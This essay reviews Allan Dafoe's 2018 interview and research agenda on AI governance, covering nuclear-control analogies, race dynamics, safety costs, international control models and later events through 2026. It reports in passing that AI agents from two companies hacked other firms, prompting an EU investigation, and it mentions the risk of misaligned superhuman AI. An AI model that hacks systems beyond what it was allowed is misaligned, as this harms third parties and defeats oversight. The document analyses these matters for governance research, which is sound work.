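# Allan Dafoe's 2018 interview on AI and global politics, compared with what followed

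## What was the 2018 interview, and what was its main argument?

On 18 May 2018 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released an interview with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, about how artificial intelligence could unsettle world politics and what people might do to prepare. The subject is now called AI governance, which covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced AI, and the study of them. The name was not yet settled in 2018, and Dafoe said his community had mostly called the subject "AI strategy". He offered "AI governance" and "AI politics" as alternatives.

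80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others most with limited time and money. The charity's research director, Robert Wiblin, interviewed Dafoe, and Keiran Harris produced the show. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) contains the full transcript. Much of the conversation is about how a listener might join the field.

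Until then, Dafoe had mainly studied why war has declined and how reputation and honour drive leaders into it. *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), CISAC's notice for a talk he gave at Stanford that January, introduced him as an assistant professor at Yale who was only "beginning research" on the international politics of AI. He had been interested in AI for much longer. For years he had ended conversations about it by reassuring friends that machines still could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 the company DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, which could. Dafoe had planned to take up AI once he had tenure, but decided he could not wait.

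Dafoe got in touch with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the dangers of machines far more capable than people. By the time of the interview, almost a dozen researchers at FHI had formed the group now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). 80,000 Hours listed Dafoe as co-director of a "Governance of AI Program" in the show notes it sent to podcast apps, but the charity's web page now lists him as director of the Centre.

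The interview took place about six months before it was published, so Dafoe's forecasts rest on what he knew in the autumn of 2017. He said he had just come from lunch after his talk at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference that the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* page (2017) dates to 3–5 November 2017. He had also just returned from the first meeting of the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies together with universities and charities. *Center Joins Partnership on AI* (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, 2017) places that meeting in Berlin in the week of 23 October. He also called existing technology "2017 AI".

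### A field two years behind

Dafoe compared AI strategy with the neighbouring field of technical AI safety, which tries to make AI systems behave as their builders intend. At a conference at Asilomar in California in early 2017, several people had told him that AI strategy was where safety had been two years earlier. Interest in safety had been largely private then, and he repeated a story about a doctoral student and a supervisor who met at an earlier conference in Puerto Rico, neither having known that the other cared about the subject. By the time of Asilomar, the leading laboratories had people working on safety. Dafoe thought social scientists had come later simply because they were further from the technology, and he expected a much more substantial research community within two years.

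Wiblin asked whether the field had anything like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper newcomers to the technical side read first, and Dafoe said no. The field had no main conference either, though he knew of one event that might become one. He was drafting a document to map the field's questions under the headings of technology, politics and institutions. In the Stanford notice, he had called scholarly attention to the AI revolution "negligible" and defined the missing subject as the problem of devising global norms, policies and institutions to make the development and use of advanced AI as beneficial as possible.

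### Why nuclear control is a poor template

Wiblin then asked whether this work was just more of the same, since scholars had spent decades studying dangerous new technologies, especially nuclear weapons. Dafoe's answer contains the main argument of the interview. He said that he and his colleagues read a great deal about early attempts to control nuclear technology, but that AI poses radically different challenges because it is worth far more economically and its dangerous uses are much harder to separate from its useful ones.

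Both reasons are easiest to understand alongside the plan he had in mind. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study controls on atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and their chair, David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. About seven weeks later, they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

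The consultants started from the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, occurred in high concentrations in few places, and had little commercial use. They wrote in the report's chapter on the boundaries of the problem that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They then sorted activities into "safe" and "dangerous". An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon. They therefore classed uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives as dangerous. Medical tracers and small research reactors counted as safe, as did power stations that had some supervision and ran on "denatured" fuel, which engineers would treat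 so that it could not readily be used in a bomb.

A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run everything dangerous, and nations and companies could do the rest. The consultants argued that inspection alone would fail because rival nations would still run the dangerous plants, and no inspectorate could police the competition between them.

Dafoe claimed that AI offers no such line. A country has little reason to take some steps in nuclear development unless it is considering a bomb, and an authority can watch the sites where they happen. But a powerful AI agent built for one task can often be easily turned to a harmful one. AI also matters more to the economy. Dafoe described it as a general-purpose technology that changes most sectors, as electricity did, whereas nuclear energy was useful but not crucial. Giving up its uranium mines in 1946 would have lost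 a country a modest industry, but handing over its AI would reduce growth in almost every sector, and it has no small, separable part to hand over instead. In a 2017 talk at EA Global in Boston, Dafoe had already concluded that stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible".

The contrast holds, but the nuclear case was less tidy than Dafoe made it look. The consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would not stay fixed. They also calculated that dangerous reactors would have to generate about as much power as safe ones, so about half of any large atomic power industry would fall under the international monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing, on which the safe power stations depended, turned out to be technically impossible. Atomic energy also looked economically important at the time. Barnard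 and colleagues thought its military and economic promise gave other nations an "overwhelming" incentive to develop it. Dafoe's view that safe and dangerous nuclear activities could be separated therefore rests partly on a hope from 1946, and his view that atomic energy had modest economic value rests partly on hindsight. AI is much harder on both counts, but the difference is one of degree.

### What the failure of 1946 can prove

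Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had chosen as US representative, presented an altered version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. This version, the Baruch Plan, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, provided for swift punishment of violators and left more of the mining and refining to private industry. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States had given up anything comparable. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed its own plan, which would destroy the existing bombs within three months and keep the veto. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

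In the interview, Dafoe called this a moment when the world "almost had strong global governance" of a powerful technology. He largely blamed Stalin for the failure, and said the episode was not a clean natural experiment on whether binding international control can work. That last point matters most for AI, because if the plan failed because of one dictator, we can learn little from it about whether the next attempt would succeed.

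His own later research makes that "almost" hard to defend. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the record from 1944 to 1951 and judged the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They found that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control, but also that many American policymakers were lukewarm or hostile, because they wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946 the administration had given up what hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. There was also a deeper problem that better diplomacy would not have removed. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed so much of the Soviet Union that Moscow would have seen it as a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that only radically different circumstances might have produced an agreement.

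They still warn that this is a single case, so the claim that 1946 was not a clean test still holds. It is less reassuring than it was in the interview, though, because inspection and security would conflict under other leaders too. They also add to the list of ways AI differs from nuclear technology. For instance, private companies lead AI's development, and its strategic value has no obvious limit, whereas extra warheads add little once a country can be sure of retaliating.

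Later scholars have repeated Dafoe's two reasons and have also proposed answers to them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. She lists AI's general-purpose character among the standard objections to the comparison, and replies that a precedent can be useful without being a template, for example by showing what will not work. The most concrete development is the proposal to control AI through computer chips, an idea Dafoe did not raise in the interview. Training the most powerful systems takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few firms make, so chips might be the point of control that uranium was for Lilienthal's consultants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that with enough preparation, checks built into chips would mostly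 face difficulties that nuclear inspectors had already overcome.

That answers part of Dafoe's second reason, since it gives the problem a physical boundary. But the boundary covers only AI development that needs very large amounts of computing, and it does not separate harmful from useful work within those projects. Hatz also notes that chips give off no radiation to detect and that a trained model, unlike a reactor, can be copied.

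### Two replies to sceptics

Wiblin asked what Dafoe would say to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, and to those who think it may come soon but will be harmless. Dafoe addressed the first group. He spoke instead about transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could radically disrupt wealth, power or world order.

His first reply was that a sensible society spreads its policy effort over many risks, as an investor spreads money. If nobody can confidently rule out a large risk, some research and policy work should go to it. This is hard to dispute because it is such a weak claim. It would justify some work on almost any possible disaster, and it doesn't help us decide between one researcher and ten thousand. The right amount of work depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much an extra year of work would reduce it. For example, it makes sense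 to put a great deal of effort into a 1% risk that a few good papers could halve, and none into a 10% risk that research can't reduce.

Dafoe had figures for the first two quantities. In Boston he reported a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He also estimated that a billion people living sustainably for a billion years would amount to 10,000 trillion lives, all of which extinction would prevent. He asked the audience not to take that number too literally. He was right to, because a stake that large makes almost any spending on any extinction risk look justified, which leaves open how much to spend. He had no estimate for the third quantity, what research would achieve. The best support for the portfolio argument in 2017 was the neglect he had described, because the first few people to work on a neglected problem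 have a fair chance of finding something useful.

Dafoe's second reply does not depend on a forecast. He thought that even if algorithms stopped improving, and people only collected more data, built more sensors and added computing power, extreme dangers could still follow, including mass unemployment, entrenched monopolies, automated repression and a less stable nuclear balance. This is the more persuasive of the two replies, because a listener who considers superintelligence a fantasy can still accept it. It also partly answers Wiblin's other sceptics, to whom Dafoe gave no separate answer.

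However, it does change the subject. Worry about unemployment is a clearer reason to study labour markets than to design institutions for machines that do not exist. In Boston, Dafoe had linked the two by saying that the long-term problems often look like the near-term ones "magnified a hundred-fold", and that the best place to act on them is often the present. That is plausible for jobs or surveillance, but less so for controlling a system more capable than its makers, because the near-term version of that problem may not resemble the later one.

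### Tractability, and reasons for hope

Towards the end, Wiblin remarked that they had talked more about problems than solutions, and that some listeners might conclude the questions were too speculative to answer. Dafoe agreed that anyone planning ten years ahead needs wide margins of error, but he denied that the problems were intractable. He said that he and his colleagues had already glimpsed useful insights and policy recommendations, but lacked time for research because they had also been building a community and speaking at events.

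Dafoe judged the field's promise by the number of ideas that people in it had but had not yet written up, so listeners had no way to check his judgment. He had said much the same in Boston months before, when he predicted a good deal of insightful published analysis within a year. Earlier in the interview, he declined to name the field's most important question because, he said, nobody yet knew which of the core problems were precise enough to work on. He did list work that people could start at once, such as historical case studies and models of technological races, which was good evidence that researchers could make progress on parts of the subject. It was still unclear whether those parts would add up to a way of governing AI.

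Wiblin's last question was whether Dafoe was optimistic. Dafoe said that he was by disposition, and that one probably has to be to do this work, but that it was hard to form a confident belief about the odds. As grounds for optimism, he said that the world has become more peaceful and prosperous by almost every measure, except possibly its exposure to existential risk from new technology. That exception weakens the point, since it is the risk at issue. He also noted that most of today's nations were once warring regions or tribes, which shows that people can build a common identity across old divisions. And he thought the gains from cooperating over AI were so large, and the losses from failing so terrible, that people who kept both in view might manage to cooperate.

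Zaidi and Dafoe later opened their study with that same hope, and found that in the 1940s it had brought wide support for international control, though much of that support was tenuous or cynical. Dafoe did not argue for it strongly in the interview. He said he was hopeful, "maybe just for literary reasons", because the story seemed to be heading for a difficult but victorious ending.

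## What did the research agenda propose to study?

Dafoe was drafting *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe, 2018) when he gave the interview, and it came out on 27 August 2018. It runs to 53 pages and consists mostly of questions. Dafoe warned readers that it could feel like a "firehose" and said they might want to skim most of it.

Dafoe introduced the subject with a scenario set a year in the future. In it, a leading AI laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in fields such as hacking, persuasion, strategy or AI research within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory does not know which abilities will arrive first, how they will combine, or how to build them safely. Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

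Dafoe focused on extreme risks because they often need attention early, markets are less likely to deal with them, and people dislike losses so strongly that preventing one does a lot of good. He also wrote that his intended readers already gave priority to extreme stakes, as many effective altruists do. He did not mean that catastrophe was likely, or even that the extreme risks were the most important ones. These are good reasons for writing about extreme risks, but an outsider can't tell from them how much attention the subject deserves compared with, say, biased hiring software. On that question, he cited a survey of AI researchers, most of whom gave at least a 15% chance that superhuman AI would turn out bad on balance. Elsewhere in the agenda, he cautioned that the same survey's forecasts were not especially reliable.

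Dafoe declined to rank the questions. He thought there was a vast range of work, which people should divide up by skill and interest, and his simplest advice was to begin with whichever questions "most grab you". But he indirectly suggested some priorities. He called international security potentially the most important part of AI politics, and he noted that questions about domestic politics matter less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many fields, arrives within ten years.

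### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe named four ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One is robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, constant surveillance and automated persuasion could let rulers find and break up opposition early. Autonomous weapons would also free dictators from their long-standing need for soldiers willing to carry out repression. Another is war between great powers, possibly nuclear. A country that expected AI to give its rival a decisive lead might attack while it still could, or automated systems might escalate a crisis faster than leaders could manage. A third is superhuman AI whose goals do not fully match human values, which could lead to human extinction.

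The fourth, "value erosion from competition", is slower. Each actor must repeatedly choose between what it cares about and what keeps it competitive. For example, a country might want people to make its military decisions, but give that up because its rivals' automated systems are faster.

Of these risks, only misaligned AI involves a system failing to do what people want. Totalitarianism, war and value erosion could happen even if AI works exactly as its owners intend, so solving the technical safety problem would not prevent them. This is the agenda's best argument for treating governance as a separate subject.

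Dafoe described all four risks as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast from the same month, he explained that when such a harm stays local, towns can try different rules and see which work best. Countries have to negotiate a common rule if the harm crosses borders, and can no longer learn from local trial and error.

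In the agenda he went further, writing that building the right institutions is plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. This is hard to reconcile with his own discussion of safety, which allows that a safe superintelligence may be nearly impossible to build. In that case, even the best institutions could only delay or forbid superintelligence.

### Planning a city

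Dafoe sorted the field's questions into three clusters and explained them by comparing AI governance to building a new city. In this comparison, the "technical landscape" is the materials and constraints, such as the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" is the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city, how they might harm one another, and how they could cooperate. "AI ideal governance" is the master plan of infrastructure, laws and norms that would make the best city.

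In the technical cluster, he wanted researchers to measure the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, data and talent, and to model how these turn into new abilities. One reason is that progress may come in jumps. He illustrated this with a function in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs:

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose AI progress requires good algorithms, computing power and data. If computing power and data are plentiful but good algorithms are missing, there is no progress. Once good algorithms are developed, progress jumps because the other inputs are already available. Dafoe called such an unused stock an overhang, and one of his examples was the world's digitised science textbooks, which no machine could yet properly read. A large overhang would give governments little warning of such a jump.

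The politics cluster ranges from domestic questions such as inequality and surveillance to trade, industrial policy, war and arms races. Dafoe expected most research to draw on more than one cluster.

The city comparison still makes the technical side look more fixed than it is, because people in AI laboratories choose what to build, while a city council cannot change how strong steel is. Jessica Cussins, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute who appeared with Dafoe on its podcast, objected on similar grounds to the idea that AI advances faster than government can respond. She said, and Dafoe agreed, that research is a human endeavour, so political and ethical decisions go into the design of the technology from the start.

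### What safety costs

The most useful idea in the technical cluster is the "safety production function", by which Dafoe meant the relation between what developers put into safety and how much safety they get. The inputs could be money, computing power, skilled people, testing time, limits on what the finished system may do, or norms that encourage staff to report risks. He did not know the shape of this function, so he placed people's views on a scale.

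On this scale, safety is easy if catastrophe can be reliably prevented with modest effort, perhaps 1–10% of the cost of developing the system. It is medium if the cost is 10–100%, and hard, or near impossible, if safety costs more than the system itself. Dafoe compared the hard case to a Moon landing without a single test launch. He also listed "We don't know" as a view.

The medium range contains four different views, because the same cost can be harmless or disastrous depending on who has to pay it:

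- Companies may already have good reason to pay, as bridge builders do.
- They may start paying once a few accidents have brought lawsuits and regulation. This assumes that accidents the world can recover from come first.
- The world may muddle through with poor incentives, as it has with nuclear weapons.
- Profit, rivalry and overconfidence may stop developers from taking enough care, especially if safety needs two more years of work after the system exists.

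We therefore can't judge how worried to be from the percentages alone. Dafoe's slides for an earlier talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, gave rougher figures of 10%, 100% and 1,000%. They also listed factors that these figures leave out, such as whether safety work can run alongside development or must wait until the end, and whether anyone can demonstrate that a system is safe. A 50% overhead is easier to bear if teams can do the safety work during development, because rivals then gain less time.

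AI is also harder to govern when developers must give up a lot of performance for safety. Dafoe thought the world could manage without radical new institutions if that loss was modest and doing slightly better than others brought little extra reward.

Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion in proportion to how well their systems perform. A hasty system scores 100 and a careful one scores 96. If both companies are careful, each earns $50 billion. If one turns hasty, its share rises to 100/196, or about 51%, and it gains about $1 billion. If a careful system scored only 60, the hasty company's share would rise to 100/160, or 62.5%, and it would gain $12.5 billion.

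A regulator who catches one cheat in ten has to set the fine at ten times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. With the shallow trade-off, the fine would be about $10 billion, which a company earning $50 billion could pay. With the steep trade-off, it would be $125 billion, more than the whole market is worth, so the regulator would have to catch far more cheats or find a stronger penalty than a fine.

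A shallow trade-off does not help, however, if a small lead brings a large reward. If every customer buys the better system, one that scores 100 takes the entire market from one that scores 96, and rushing is worth $50 billion.

### Races, and when rivals cooperate

Dafoe defined a technology race as a situation in which "there are large gains from relative advantage". These gains give the competitors strong reasons to trade away safety, transparency, accountability or democracy. Under this definition, two companies or countries can be in a race without any hostility between them.

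Dafoe asked whether a close race is always more dangerous. He thought it plausible that it is, since a leader with a long lead can slow down without falling behind, but he cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the racers are far apart. If close races are worse, leading developers should arguably keep their methods from spreading, which goes against the openness that AI researchers valued in 2018.

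Talk of a race may also help to start one, a criticism that Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made in a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. Dafoe cited them on the harm that the framing can do. He treated a race as a possibility, and included as a research question how far policymakers and the public already thought in those terms. But two of his four headings on international security are about races, so a reader could easily get the impression that worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

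Dafoe wrote that international cooperation often begins with informal norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and ends in institutions. He offered six conjectures about when countries would cooperate over transformative AI.

| Cooperation is more likely if | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1. Both sides see a strong interest in reaching an agreement | Could be good, if they come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human survival |
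| 2. They otherwise trust each other | Fairly good, because China and the West got on better than the rivals in other arms races |
| 3. They agree on what a deal should contain and what counts as keeping it | Unpromising |
| 4. Others can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unpromising, though new technical methods might help |
| 5. A side that keeps its word loses little if the other cheats | Unpromising, though new technical methods might help |
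| 6. The sides have little else to gain from cheating | Unpromising |

The fifth condition depends partly on "breakout time", which is how long a country that abandons the agreement needs to gain a dangerous lead. If it needs five years, the others can respond, but if it needs five weeks, they may not notice. Faster detection gives them more time to react, so checking compliance also helps them survive a betrayal. Dafoe's call for technical research on both is therefore sensible.

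The sixth condition is harder to meet. Dafoe defined a race as a contest with large gains from getting ahead, so the incentive to cheat is high whenever there is a race to stop. Better inspection can make cheating riskier without reducing those gains. His optimism about trust was also questionable when he wrote it, because in the same document he mentions Western fears that China was unfairly extracting technology and links them to President Trump's trade war.

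### Four models of outside control

One way to escape a race is to give a third party some authority over it. Dafoe described four models, each stronger than the last. He had international bodies in mind, whereas most of what exists in late 2026 is national, regional or voluntary.

The weakest model is an international agency that sets and administers safety standards. Dafoe thought it almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing, because countries can't accuse each other of breaking a rule until they agree on what the rule is. The closest equivalent in force is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission reports most of the relevant developers have signed. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments. Both are global, but they assess evidence and discuss policy rather than set standards.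 Governments have also founded AI security institutes, which test advanced models. Britain opened the first in 2023 without giving it regulatory powers. The institutes share methods through an international network, but each answers to its own government.

Dafoe's second model was a body that would also check compliance, rule on violations and then authorise states to impose sanctions. He compared it to the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. American policy has since adopted compliance checks, but not a body to rule on violations. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them,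 an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. They will also work for the companies they audit, unlike an inspector from Vienna, who does not work for the country under inspection.

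The third model is an institution strong enough to enforce cooperation. The European Commission comes closest to both this and the second model, since it checks compliance, rules on violations and punishes them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission gained new powers over general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026 under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require a developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, wherever the developer is headquartered.

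For the hasty company in the invented $100 billion market, a 3% fine would be less than $2 billion. That could deter it from chasing an extra $1 billion if the Commission caught most offenders, but not from chasing $12.5 billion. The threat of losing the European market is a much stronger deterrent than the fine. The Commission may also lack the staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The group recommended at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose AI by 2030.

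A first test is under way. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December and that formal proceedings could begin that month.

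Even if the Commission wins, it has power only over companies that offer models in Europe. The Act exempts AI built purely for military or national security use, so it could not restrain two governments racing each other. Dafoe wanted an institution most for that case.

Dafoe named his last model after the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. It would be a global AI project with a monopoly on strategically important systems, far enough outside the great powers' control that none of them could use it against the others. Neither the AI Act nor the White House accord resembles this, because both leave AI systems with the companies that build them. Dafoe asked what could persuade great powers to give up so much control, but he had no answer.

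### The least developed cluster

Whether anyone should want such an authority is a question for ideal governance. Dafoe admitted that this cluster was the least developed, both in the agenda and among the people working on the subject. It takes up four pages of the agenda, compared with nineteen for the technical landscape and fourteen for politics. He wanted researchers to find values that different groups could agree on, design institutions to serve them, and describe the benefits of cooperation simply enough to motivate people. He also urged the field to recruit political scientists and constitutional scholars instead of reinventing their work.

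The hardest problem in this cluster is how to prevent some of the catastrophes on the agenda's list without enabling another. Dafoe thought that preventing extreme risks might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. Anyone who wanted the robust totalitarianism he had listed first would want to control a body with those powers. He recognised this, describing security and autonomy as principles in tension, and listed the protections that countries already use against capture, such as fair elections, independent courts and divided powers. He did not say how any of them would work for a global authority with no voters of its own.

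Under his last heading, "Positive Visions", Dafoe argued that the gains from safe AI are so vast that it is foolish to squabble over relative shares if doing so makes safe development less likely. This argument could help with the first of his six conditions by making both sides want an agreement. It does less to reduce the temptation to cheat, since a company or country that fully agrees with it still gains by getting ahead.

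## How have the interview's warnings and forecasts held up?

In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe named four extreme risks that could follow even if algorithms never improved beyond their 2017 level: mass unemployment and inequality, national rivalry over a few dominant companies, automated surveillance and repression, and a less stable nuclear balance.

Algorithms have kept improving, which makes it hard to test what Dafoe said about frozen technology. A harm that has appeared since then may come from abilities that no system had in 2017, so it can't confirm his claim. The absence of a harm tells us slightly more, because if much stronger AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, weaker AI probably would not have caused it by now either. This is still weak evidence, since Dafoe gave no dates and said only that these outcomes were possible.

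### Jobs and inequality

Dafoe thought AI might keep pushing people out of their occupations, so that they constantly had to retrain, or might leave a large share of the population unemployed. Neither has happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what followed. He found no large effects on employment or GDP so far, as most forecasters had expected.

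One reason may be that AI still assists with only a small share of work. Todd reports that it assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. If those tasks are of average length and AI halved the time they take, it would save less than 3% of working time.

The evidence on inequality is mostly about access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably under 10%. That gap could widen differences in income, but the usage figures don't show that it has. Layoffs are also hard to interpret, because a company that cuts staff while buying AI may also have weak sales or may have hired too many people earlier.

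### Dominant companies and economic nationalism

Dafoe expected AI services to favour monopolies. An extra customer costs a digital service almost nothing and supplies data that improves the product, which attracts more customers. His examples were Facebook, Google and Amazon. He thought countries might respond by protecting their own "AI champion", as they had with oil, cars and aircraft, and so move away from free trade.

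AI has made a few companies enormous, but the incumbents of 2017 did not shut out newcomers. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, according to Todd. But it relied on investment and computing power from Amazon and Google, so these older companies kept a stake in its success.

The industry's costs have also changed. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) explains that language models had resembled software, which is expensive to develop but cheap to provide to each extra customer, a pattern that tends to leave an industry with a handful of firms. If models use much more computing power for each answer, every customer costs more to serve, and smaller firms may have more room to compete.

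Dafoe was right that economic nationalism would grow. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has since both tightened and loosened the rules. China had already kept American companies out of much of its market when Dafoe spoke. But the US government defended its chip controls mainly on military grounds, so they are poor evidence that monopoly caused the rise in economic nationalism.

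### Surveillance and robotic repression

Dafoe described sensors and algorithms that could recognise people by their face or walk, work out who might threaten a political objective, and aim persuasion at them. Wiblin said "we're basically already there", and Dafoe agreed. He was partly describing what already existed in 2017, so he can't get much credit for predicting it.

Human Rights Watch documented one such system in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Police in Xinjiang used a platform that combined personal data and flagged people for investigation, and officials entered many of the details through a phone app. Mass surveillance there predated today's AI. Automated persuasion has improved since, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which AI-generated content influenced people as effectively as human writing.

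Dafoe also warned that rulers could use autonomous weapons where soldiers might refuse to fire on citizens. No government is known to have kept power this way. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, it used soldiers and police against protesters. Some police officers fled the country rather than shoot, but their refusal did not save the protesters.

### Finding missile submarines

The nuclear risk is the most speculative of the four. Strategic stability means no nuclear power gains by striking first, because the other side could still retaliate. Dafoe considered submarines and mobile launchers the most secure platforms for retaliatory missiles. He suggested that AI could find most of them by analysing satellite images, data from undersea sensors and even social networks. Hypersonic missiles would also leave leaders less time to decide how to respond.

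An attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines at once. Suppose a country has *n* submarines at sea, and an attacker has a probability *p* of destroying each one before it can fire. If these attempts are independent, the chance that at least one submarine survives is:

1 − pⁿ

With *p* at 90%, a lone submarine has a 10% chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one of ten survives is 65%. Britain normally keeps one at sea, so it would have to worry much sooner than the United States. The 65% figure assumes that each submarine is found independently, which may be too optimistic. A new sensing method that reveals one submarine might reveal all of them, and a fleet of ten would then be no more likely to have a survivor than a fleet of one.

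There is no public evidence that any country can find another's missile submarines at sea. The United States and Britain are building new ones meant to serve for decades, which suggests that their navies expect them to stay hidden. This is only moderately reassuring, because a country that had learned to find them would keep it secret. Relations between nuclear powers have worsened since 2018, but much of that is due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not AI.

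### Can a remark start an arms race?

In September 2017, news media around the world reported Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Dafoe pointed out that Putin was on television, speaking to students about their science projects. The remark seemed improvised and did not set out Russian policy. Putin also said that Russia would share its AI with the world, which attracted less attention.

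Dafoe worried about the coverage because belief alone can start a race. If one country thinks its rival considers AI strategic, it has to prepare for what the rival might do, even if it doesn't see AI that way itself.

We can see how this works with invented payoffs. Two countries each get 10 if both hold back and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A country that puts the chance of its rival racing at *q* does better by racing when:

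8(1 − q) + 3q > 10(1 − q)

This holds when *q* is above 40%, so a speech that raised *q* from 30% to 50% could start a race that neither country wanted. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each country would race whatever it believed about the other, and careful language would make no difference. Dafoe's advice to speak carefully therefore matters most when the gains from getting ahead are modest.

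China, not Russia, became the main rival of the United States in AI, and both countries now treat AI as something to withhold. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad. Exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

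This fits poorly with the agenda's premise that China and the West were relatively cooperative. But Dafoe was comparing them with the rivals in earlier arms races, and some of that contrast remains. China's draft leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps, and exempts technology that is already public. China also nominated an adviser to the report by Bengio and colleagues. The report's published list of nominating countries does not include the United States, though American researchers worked on it.

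It is much harder to say whether talk of a race caused any of this. AI has become valuable enough that both governments might have acted the same way even if Putin had never mentioned it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also tighten control at home. The agenda's research subjects included securitisation, in which a state comes to treat AI research and companies as matters of national security. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a clear case. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

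The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

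Anthropic tried to rule out two of the uses Dafoe had warned about before any order was given, whereas he had relied on soldiers to refuse an order. The government treated the company's ability to refuse as a danger. This shows how a state can pressure a company without taking it over, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon planned either use.

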